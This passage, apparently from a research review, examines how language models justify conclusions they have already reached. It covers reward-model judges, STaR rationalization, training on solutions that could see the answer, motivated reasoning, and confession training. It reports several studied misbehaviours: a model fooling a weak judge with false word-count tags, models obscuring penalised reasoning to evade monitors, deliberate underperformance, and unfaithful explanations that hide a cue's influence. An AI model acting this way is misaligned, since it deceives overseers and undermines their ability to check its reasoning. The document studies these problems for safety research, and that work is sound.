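Lai and colleagues, whose work includes the unlucky presenter, use a stricter test. A grading model picks out the factors that decided the comparison in a reference rationale, then checks whether the judge's rationale names them. The result is simply pass or fail. Their main measure is the share of right verdicts that come with a failing rationale:

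spurious correctness = (right verdicts with failing rationales) / (all right verdicts).

For example, the reward model RRM-32B gave the right verdict on 74.7% of the HelpSteer3 comparisons, but the rationales for 59% of those right verdicts failed the check. That 59% is its spurious correctness. Qwen3-14B was right on 74.1% of the comparisons, with a spurious correctness of 40%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would consider the two models about equally good.

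Larger and more capable models generally did better. With extended reasoning, GPT-5's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell from 20.5% to 11.7%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 24.9% to 29.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 also got worse with reasoning on the other two benchmarks that Lai and colleagues used.

### Effects on the model that a judge trains

If a reward model picks responses for their bullet points, a model trained on its verdicts might learn to use more of them. To test for this, Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as reward models in two otherwise identical RLHF runs on Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The trained model's average score on eight benchmarks improved from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

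This is one comparison between two judges that differ in many ways, so it can't show that poor rationales caused the collapse. The reward in these runs depended only on the verdicts, and the model being trained never saw the rationales, so the poor rationales were at most a symptom of whatever made RRM-32B's verdicts exploitable.

Lai and colleagues also compared seven reward models. They measured how often each one gave both a correct verdict and a passing rationale, and correlated this with the average benchmark score of the model trained with it. The correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on which dataset they used to test the reward models. The accuracy of verdicts alone had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the benchmark score.

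Much of this difference comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Checking the rationales still seems to help predict which reward models will work well, but the advantage over accuracy is much smaller, and six related models are too few to measure it precisely. Checking rationales may be most useful for catching an occasional bad reward model that has acceptable accuracy.

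### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge this way, its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it, which would be conclusion-first justification. However, they did not test whether the judge picked the winner first, and a judge that compares the replies without writing the comparison down could give the same kind of praise.

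Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in a 14-billion-parameter judge, whose spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their 8-billion-parameter judge hardly changed.

Both groups responded by rewarding a rationale only when the verdict is also right. In the version by Lai and colleagues, called R-Align, the judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and its rationale passes the check, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues multiply two scores:

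reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (average precision of the reasons).

Average precision is higher when the judge lists the matching reasons earlier. Suppose people made four points and the judge lists four reasons, of which the first and third match. The share of reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. If the third and fourth reasons had matched instead, the score would be (1/3 + 2/4)/4 ≈ 0.21.

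Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning, since nothing in the reward connected the two. A rationale therefore may not explain the verdict, because a model can learn to write reasons that people agree with while something else determines its choice.

The next table compares judges trained from the same starting model, with and without a reward for reasons. The last row shows a third method, described below.

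| Method | Starting model | Test | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench, right with the replies in either order | 48.3% | 52.0% |

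Models trained with the improved judges also performed better. The model trained with the 14-billion-parameter R-Align judge averaged 61.7 on the eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the model trained with a verdict-only judge. Most of this gain was on tests of general conversation. With the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge, the trained model's score on one test of following precise instructions fell from 32.0 before RLHF to 26.9, although its overall average improved. Wang and colleagues report a gain from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing and a smaller one, from 19.1% to 21.2%, on hard prompts.

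Rewarding reasons might improve verdicts because the reward is harder to earn by luck. A judge that picks at random earns the full verdict-only reward half the time, but it will rarely guess the annotators' reasons. The improvement might also come from extra information, since the judges trained on reasons received human comments or a stronger model's analysis of each comparison and the verdict-only judges did not. The experiments do not separate these two effects.

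### Whose reasons count as correct?

These methods depend on reference rationales, which for two of Lai and colleagues' three benchmarks are themselves conclusion-first justifications. For those two, Lai and colleagues had only the label saying which reply people preferred. They gave Gemini 3 Pro that label and told it to explain why the winning reply was better, not to decide for itself. If it found no important difference, it was to justify the label by minor factors such as tone or brevity.

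This matters most on PPE-Preference, where Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the label only 62.7% of the time when it judged the comparisons itself. For more than a third of the comparisons, it had apparently written a reference rationale for a verdict it would not have given.

Gemini 3 Pro also graded every rationale, including its own, against these references. It had the lowest spurious correctness of any model on all three benchmarks, with only 1.6% on PPE-Preference. It may be the best judge, but it would also score well if it simply agreed with its own way of describing a comparison. Lai and colleagues checked its grading against human grading on 53 rationales and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). All 53 came from HelpSteer3, where Gemini had produced the references by combining comments from human annotators, so the check doesn't show whether the references it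 wrote from labels alone are any good.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison can have several valid explanations, so a good rationale may fail because it differs from the reference. They reply that advanced models' low failure rates suggest strong judges mostly agree on what matters. This argument has some merit, since on PPE-Preference, GPT-5 with extended reasoning failed 6.9% of the time, while RRM-32B failed 62.4%. A gap this large probably reflects a real difference in quality, even if the exact rates depend on Gemini's preferences.

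Human reasons avoid only some of these problems. In the ad example, the user didn't say whether the limit of 100 meant words or characters, yet a judge loses a quarter of its score if it doesn't apply the annotators' interpretation. The lists of human points also include only faults that could be corrected, so training against them will tend to remove praise even when it is accurate. This may be part of why one-sided praise fell to 0.05% after training by Wang and colleagues.

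The 40% ceiling is hard to interpret without knowing how well one person's reasons would match another's. If two careful annotators agreed on only half of their points, 40% would be an excellent score. Wang and colleagues found that the scores barely depended on which model did the matching, and that judges ranked similarly on creative writing with different annotators. These findings show that the measure is consistent, but not what a perfect judge would score.

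A judge's rationale can match the reasons human annotators gave without being faithful to how the judge reached its verdict. The annotators' reasons may not even be what caused their preferences, since people sometimes explain choices they never made. Training a judge to match human reasons makes its rationales more plausible to people, which could make unfaithful ones harder to notice.

### Checking a rationale against the replies themselves

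Sun and colleagues developed a method that needs no reference rationale. Their "decision certificate supervision" treats a rationale as an argument and gives it three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Soundness:** whether its claims about the replies are true and its inferences follow. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it rests on.
- **Coverage:** whether it addresses the issues that a separate model has listed as important.
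- **Decision support:** whether its verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero.

Decision support counts every criterion that a rationale leaves out against the chosen reply. For scientific questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for instruction following, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale for choosing reply A establishes only that A is better on correctness. The other criteria then count for reply B, so the margin for A is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. The researchers rescale this from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, which gives a score of 0.40. If the rationale also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the margin becomes 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the score rises to 0.65.

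In one of their examples, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Reply A gives the correct answer, 6.62 hours. Reply B gives about five minutes because of a unit conversion error. Two rationales favored A, but only one identified the error. The other described B's answer as factually correct and favored A mainly for its presentation.

| | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
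|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies B's error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Accepts B's answer | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

Training on verdicts would treat these two as equally good. Sun and colleagues instead use DPO to favor the first kind. About 3,000 of their roughly 8,000 training pairs contrast two rationales that reached the same right verdict. In the rest, they always favor the right verdict over the wrong one, however good the reasons for the wrong one are.

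The trained judges also gave more reasons that matched human ones, though they had not trained on any human reasons. Their average precision on the human lists rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but only to 0.22 when the researchers left out the pairs with the same verdict. This is better evidence of improved reasoning than a gain on the method's own scores would be.

The coverage score is the weakest of the three. GPT-4o-mini, which listed the important issues, found only 29% of those that human annotators had raised, and the larger GPT-4o did no better. When the researchers deliberately damaged rationales, the overall score fell noticeably for 90% of those with invented evidence and 92% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67% of those with key points removed. The method is therefore least reliable at detecting omissions, and a one-sided case misleads by leaving things out. It also wrongly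 penalized about a fifth of the rationales to which the researchers had added only true but irrelevant details.

R-Align's advantage over verdict-only training may not hold on other data. Sun and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between replies, and it scored 72.8%. Their own judge, built on the same base model, scored 73.5% when trained only on verdicts and 76.2% with their method. The comparison is imperfect because the two judges also differ in their training sets.

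### Do better reasons reduce hidden influences?

Sun and colleagues come closest to testing whether rationales respond to evidence. In each of 1,000 pairs of replies, they made a small edit to one reply that changed an important fact about it, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed accordingly. For their Llama judge, training raised the share of updated rationales from 64.5% to 88.9%. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. For the Qwen judge, the first share rose from 87.2% to 93.4% and the second fell from 30.5% to 7.3%.

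These rationales clearly depend on the content of the replies. But the test checks the rationale, not the verdict, so a judge could describe every edit correctly and still choose by length or author label. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

The order of the replies provides some indirect evidence because, like the position of the stockings, it is irrelevant to quality but can change a verdict without appearing in the reasons. On HelpSteer3, Sun and colleagues' Qwen judge picked the same reply in both orders 67.9% of the time before training and 81.4% afterward, although the training did not target order. In a separate test on RM-Bench, adding the pairs with equally correct verdicts raised the share of comparisons that the Llama judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. Adding the pairs also increased the amount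 of training data, which could explain part of that gain.

Supervising reasons may therefore weaken at least one hidden influence on verdicts. To test whether it weakens others, researchers could repeat the label swaps by Marioriyad and colleagues on two judges that differ only in whether their training rewarded reasons. If the judge rewarded for its reasons gave better-sounding rationales but its verdicts shifted just as much as the other judge's, the training would have improved the justification without changing the decision.

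## Which training set-ups reward conclusion-first justification?

Most training set-ups allow a model to justify a conclusion it has already reached, and a few teach it to do so. The clearest evidence comes from models trained on solutions that another model run wrote while it could see the answer. Those solutions were all correct, but the models trained on them did much worse at mathematics than models trained on solutions written without access to the answer.

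### The same words earn the same reward

Training usually scores a model on the question, its written reasoning and its answer. Call these *q*, *t* and *a*, and the reward *r*(*q*, *t*, *a*). A model might work through the problem, or it might settle on an answer and then compose reasons for it. The average reward for either route is

the sum, over every possible *t* and *a*, of P(*t*, *a* | *q*, route) × *r*(*q*, *t*, *a*).

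Whether a model reasons its way to an answer or picks the answer first can affect how often it produces each output, but not the reward for that output. If both processes produce the same words equally often, they get the same reward on average. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes a similar point about training data, that someone who sees only the question, the rationale and the answer can't tell whether the rationale produced the answer or came afterward.

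Training therefore favors deriving an answer only where doing so leads to better outputs. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 97% of the time when it picks an answer at once and 98% of the time when it reasons first. Reasoning first then adds almost nothing to its reward. On a hard calculation, the figures might be 10% and 60%, so a model that skipped the reasoning would lose most of its reward. A question of taste may have no right answer to derive. If researchers assign a debater its answer, reasoning can't improve that answer.

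The risk of conclusion-first justification should be highest for easy questions, matters of taste and assigned positions, and lowest for hard problems with answers that can be checked. When reasoning to an answer and justifying one already chosen earn the same reward, we can't predict that a model will rationalize, because it may keep whatever habit it had before.

### How well the predictions hold

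The contrast between easy and hard questions fits the evidence well. DeepSeek-R1, for example, often settled early on its answers to recall questions but generally worked out its answers to graduate-level science questions as it wrote. However, a model that can recall an answer will probably settle on it early regardless of its training, so these results don't show that the reward was responsible.

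There is less evidence on matters of taste. In the main example, Mirtaheri and Belkin found that hints swayed the tested models more on common-sense questions than on algebra, but that experiment didn't vary the reward either.

Training on hard problems with checkable answers can still reward conclusion-first justification. Someone may have left a solution in the prompt, or the answer may be easier to guess than to prove. A reward based only on the final answer would have counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortcut on the Putnam problem as a success. The risk is lowest when a model can't earn the reward without doing the reasoning.

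### Rewarding answers alone

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write a rationale and an answer for each question, then trained it on the rationales that ended in a right answer. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the same filter for judges that write rationales.

The filter passes rationales whose answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model can reason its way to 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. On 100 yes/no questions, it reasons its way to 40 correct answers and guesses 30 more correctly, so 30 of the 70 rationales that pass (43%) support a guess. With five options the share is 12 of 52 (23%), and with open-ended numerical answers it is close to zero. Zelikman and colleagues report this pattern and warn that yes/no decisions yield many poor rationales.

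They also describe some poor rationales in which the model stated that the answer must have a certain property, asserted that one option had it, and concluded that this option was correct without explaining why. Sampling more varied rationales made the problem worse, because it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. On arithmetic, the written steps of models trained this way eventually became meaningless.

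As described earlier, training on verdicts alone also made some AI judges give worse reasons, even when their verdicts were right.

### Rewarding approval and persuasion

When raters reward explanations for looking convincing, an explanation earns nothing extra for describing how the model reached its answer. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved more wrong outputs after the model was trained with RLHF. Ferreira and colleagues found that selecting replies with a reward model usually made unfaithful explanations more common.

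Penalizing suspicious reasoning may not prevent conclusion-first justification. Howe and Carroll cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models penalized for the content of their reasoning learned to obscure it. A model can avoid such a penalty by changing its behavior or by changing only what it writes, and both earn the same reward if the overseer can't tell them apart.

Training debaters to win with answers assigned by developers is the most direct way to reward conclusion-first justification, because that is the task itself. If one of two answers is wrong, half of the debaters have to defend a wrong answer, and they can earn a reward only by persuading the judge. An opponent may make false arguments less successful, but it doesn't give the debater with the wrong answer any reason to look for the truth. Debaters who chose their own answers, as in the original proposal, would have more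 to gain from working out which answer was right before the debate.

The debate experiments described earlier don't settle whether this habit carries over to other uses of the model. Khan and colleagues, for example, made their debaters more persuasive mainly by selecting the best of several arguments, which doesn't change the model itself.

### STaR's "rationalization" step

A filter that keeps only right answers gives a model nothing to learn from on the problems it fails. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they called "rationalization". The procedure starts with a set of questions and answers, plus about ten worked examples of reasoning. Each round has five steps:

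1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. The program keeps each rationale that leads to the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. The program keeps the new rationale if it ends in the right answer.
4. The program removes the hint from the prompt, so that the training example looks as if the model had found the rationale unaided.
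5. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on both sets of rationales, then use it for the next round.

In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The rationale is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, and a cart makes the most sense.

The extra step helped GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After one round of training, its accuracy on two-digit addition rose from less than 1% to 32%. The model could also learn to add numbers of several lengths at once, whereas without the step it mostly had to master one length before the next. On common-sense questions, the step raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model about 30 times as large. On grade-school mathematics, it raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but the step supplied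 just 0.5% of the training questions there.

On common-sense questions, people also preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones. But they were ranking how well each rationale justified the answer, so their preferences don't show whether the rationale had produced the answer.

### What a model learns from answers it was shown

Newer models can lose more from training on reasoning written to reach a known answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B solved the same 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In one, it saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the answer and was asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept only correct solutions and trained a copy of the model on each set. They ran a similar experiment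 with programming problems.

| Test | Trained on solutions written without the answer | Trained on solutions written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% |
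| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% |

The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on its own unaided solutions did no harm. Solutions written with the answer tended to be shorter, but length doesn't explain the gap. When Lee and colleagues cut the unaided solutions to matching lengths, the model trained on them still scored 95.0%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of harm on multiple-choice questions to how little derivation such questions need. This is doubtful for GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek-R1 seemed to rely on its reasoning. The untrained Qwen model also scored only 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in their tests, compared with 58.1% in tests by Peng and colleagues. It may have been reasoning less than usual, which would hide any harm.

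The instruction mattered more than seeing the answer. When Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt but told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the trained model scored 90.7% on MATH-500. With two more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

Much of the harm came from solutions that stated the answer early. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of the solutions written with the answer available, compared with 27% of those written without it. A model trained only on the early-answer solutions scored 64.2%. When Lee and colleagues deleted only the line where each of these solutions first gave the answer, the score rose to 88.8%. Most of the remaining text was presumably still written to reach a known answer, so the model may have mainly learned to state an answer before working it out, which it can't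 do reliably on a new problem.

The trained models picked up this habit to some extent. On problems that every version solved, the model trained on solutions written with the answer gave its answer early 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the other model. But it also wrote longer responses, and the gap shrank to 2–4 points when the researchers defined "early" by the number of characters from the start instead of by the share of the response. The same model failed to reach any answer on about 7% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other.

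The damage ranged from 1 to 30 points across eight models and was larger in models that more often stated the answer early when they could see it (a correlation of 0.96). Developers can measure this tendency before training anything, but eight models are too few to predict the damage precisely.

STaR shows the model the correct answer only for problems it has failed. When Lee and colleagues imitated this with Qwen3-8B, adding the extra solutions lowered its score from 95.2% to 91.2%. A weaker model's score fell by 1.5 points. This doesn't contradict the original STaR result, which used GPT-J. That model could barely solve many of its training problems, so even a flawed rationale could teach it something. Qwen3-8B could already reason well, and the extra solutions partly replaced its way of reasoning with a worse one.

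*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) suggests, through a direct test, that a supplied answer can strongly steer a model. A model shown wrong answers to 44 science questions reproduced them 59.1% of the time, about four to five times the rate for a model with no place for an answer in its input. The model may have been reasonably deferring to answers it took to be correct, but another model that learned from its reasoning would still learn to defend mistakes.

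### A habit that later instructions forbid

In the STaR procedure, someone gives the model the conclusion. Howe and Carroll studied conclusions that a model favors because of its earlier training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings, rewarding it in one for complying with harmful requests and in the other four for recommending a safe option, a risky option, an immediate payoff and a larger delayed payoff, respectively.

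Each setting had about 230 to 240 training examples. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every example, and the researchers trained it toward the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. In the four choice settings, the score depended on the recommendation and on whether the response had the right format, but not on the quality of the reasoning.

The researchers then gave the model written principles that called for the opposite behavior. For example, a model that had learned to recommend immediate payoffs received principles that favored long-term benefit. One such model chose the immediate payoff and dismissed the future benefit on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

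Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). As training went on, the models followed the principles less, and motivated reasoning rose in every setting. To check the ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 responses. The researcher's ratings matched Gemini's exactly on 27 and were within one point on 46. If ratings of 3 or more count as motivated, agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But all 50 responses came from one round of one setting, so they don't show how accurate Gemini's ratings were elsewhere.

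The prompt may have encouraged this behavior. In the four choice settings, it had the model state which response it believed was correct before working through the principles. Howe and Carroll note that the model had the principles from the start, so they could have influenced its first statement. But a model that has just named an option is likely to continue in a way that fits it. With a stricter prompt that went straight to the principles, the models complied more often on average. Motivated reasoning usually still increased during training, though less smoothly.

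The reward argument helps explain the result. Training made the model more likely to reach one conclusion but did not reward it for saying when that conclusion broke a rule. The model would have earned the same reward if it had written that it was recommending the immediate payoff despite the principles. When the prompt asks for a discussion of the principles, text that reconciles them with the recommendation may be the most natural continuation. This kind of reasoning can also mislead the monitors that developers use to check a model's behavior.

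Howe and Carroll ran each condition only once and tested it on only about 60 examples. They doubt that a leading AI company would train a model entirely on data that conflicts with its later instructions, and ask what would happen if only 5% of the data conflicted. None of the five tasks required much reasoning, so the result may not extend to problems where a model has to reason to get the answer.

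### What each remedy tells the trainer

If a model writes the same justification whether it reasons its way to an answer or picks the answer first, a trainer can't reward one process over the other from the text alone. The trainer needs either information that isn't in the text or control over how the model produces the text.

**Hiding the answer.** The simplest way to avoid training a model to reason toward a supplied answer is to withhold the answer. The model may still choose its own answer first and then justify it, but the trainer knows it wasn't working backward from one it had been given. When the model can't solve a problem unaided, developers lose that example or need a stronger model.

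Peng and colleagues keep the answer visible but have the model write an outline first. Each step in the outline has a tag, such as "plan" or "inference", and a summary that avoids specific results, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes its full reasoning from the outline. This method reduced all three of their measures of dependence on the answer. Training Qwen3-8B on ordinary reasoning written toward known answers lowered its AIME 2025 score from 70.0% to 33.3%. With the best version of the outline method, the score fell only to 44.2%.

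Part of that drop probably came from the training data, which contained little competition mathematics. On open-ended requests, the outline method did better than reasoning written without the answer, scoring 48.2 against 45.2 on one benchmark. Hiding the answer may therefore not always be best when developers have good answers to train on.

Peng and colleagues found that telling a model not to reveal the answer until the end made its reasoning depend more on the answer. Lee and colleagues found that a similar instruction helped, but they also told the model to derive the solution from scratch, and they used mathematics problems with short answers rather than general requests with long replies. Either difference could have affected the result.

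A trainer can learn whether a cue changed a model's answer by asking the question with and without the cue. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* uses this comparison to reward reasoning that lets a second model predict what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, then learns from the new version.

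For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on questions about whether one sentence implies another, the share of influential cues that a monitor detected rose from 12% to 87% after training, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's donut and adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion but said no because the offense was minor, without admitting that the opinion had influenced it. After training, the model still deferred to the user but said so. It argued that eating the donut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered no.

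The method worked on new cues of a similar kind but barely helped with cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, a score that balances detection against false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues favoring an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* inserts words into questions and rewards the model for disclosing only those that influenced its answer. For example, a model might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report to be helpful, but change the motive to taking credit when the text says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. Its explanation should then cite "secretly". The model writes this explanation after making its decision, so a faithful explanation doesn't have to come first.

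After training, the correlation between an inserted word's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B, where 1 is perfect. Models trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision learned to detect the influence but still didn't mention it in their explanations.

These gains are hard to interpret exactly because the researchers labelled the influential words before training and never updated the labels. The model could therefore also have improved its score by changing its decisions to match the labels. Training on inserted words transferred only weakly to users' opinions in Llama (a correlation of 0.18) and did not transfer in Qwen.

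*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead finds an influential word in advance and builds a training explanation around it. It calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because fully faithful ones are not available to copy.

Rerunning questions is probably the most practical way to distinguish two models that write the same words, but it tests only the influences that the trainer thinks to vary.

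A model's activations can differ even when the text is identical. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how their activations affect one another, and which parts of the input influenced an output. They used the results of interpretability methods as the correct answers. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even a more capable one, which suggests that models can make some use of access to their own computation. The explanations can be only as accurate as the methods that supply the training answers.

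Probes like those of Mirtaheri and Belkin could also help developers remove motivated reasoning from training data. Using the probes as a reward would be riskier, because a model might learn to evade them much as it can learn to evade a penalty on its text.

**Asking for a separate report.** OpenAI has trained models to write a "confession" after their main response, with a reward that depends only on the confession's honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting to misconduct does not reduce the reward a model receives for its main response.

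The report is also text, and a judge that can't check it may reward a false one. Barak and colleagues argue that honest reports will still usually earn more reward because they are easier to verify. For example, if the judge accepts false reports half of the time and honest reports with evidence 80% of the time, honest reports earn more on average even though the judge is unreliable.

In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to fool a weak judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge became worse at catching these failures, but the model's confessions became almost perfectly accurate, even though the same weak judge graded them.

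A judge can easily verify a wrong word count once it is pointed out, but has much less to check when a model confesses that it chose its answer first and found reasons later. This method should therefore work less well for conclusion-first justification, and the early results fit that expectation. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced a model, monitors often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid a high score.

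In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) train models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. This gives more reliable information to the trainer, who knows which answers are false and can therefore tell whether an admission is honest. But the trainer still doesn't know what led the model to its answer.

Rewarding a judge for matching reference reasons, as R-Align does, tells the trainer which reasons are good, but not whether they produced the verdict.

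### The set-ups compared

| Set-up | What earns the reward | Evidence | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding answers alone | A right answer or verdict | Zelikman and colleagues found many poor rationales where guessing is easy; some judges' reasons got worse | Use problems with answers that are hard to guess, and check the reasons too |
| Rewarding convincing explanations | Approval from a rater or reward model | People approved more wrong outputs after RLHF, and unfaithful explanations usually became more common, but the experiments were small or flawed | Tell the reward model whether a cue changed the answer, or reward explanations that disclose it |
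| Training debaters to win assigned sides | The judge's vote | Follows from the task; whether the habit carries over to other tasks is unknown | Let debaters choose their answers, and give the judge evidence it can check |
| Teaching from rationales written for a known answer | Imitating the rationale | Lee and colleagues found a 16-point loss in competition mathematics; Zelikman and colleagues found gains for a weak model | Hide the answer, or have the model derive or outline the solution first |
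| Training a habit that later instructions forbid | The habit, whatever the reasoning | Howe and Carroll found more motivated reasoning in all five settings, in one small model | Going straight to the principles helps somewhat; no full remedy yet |
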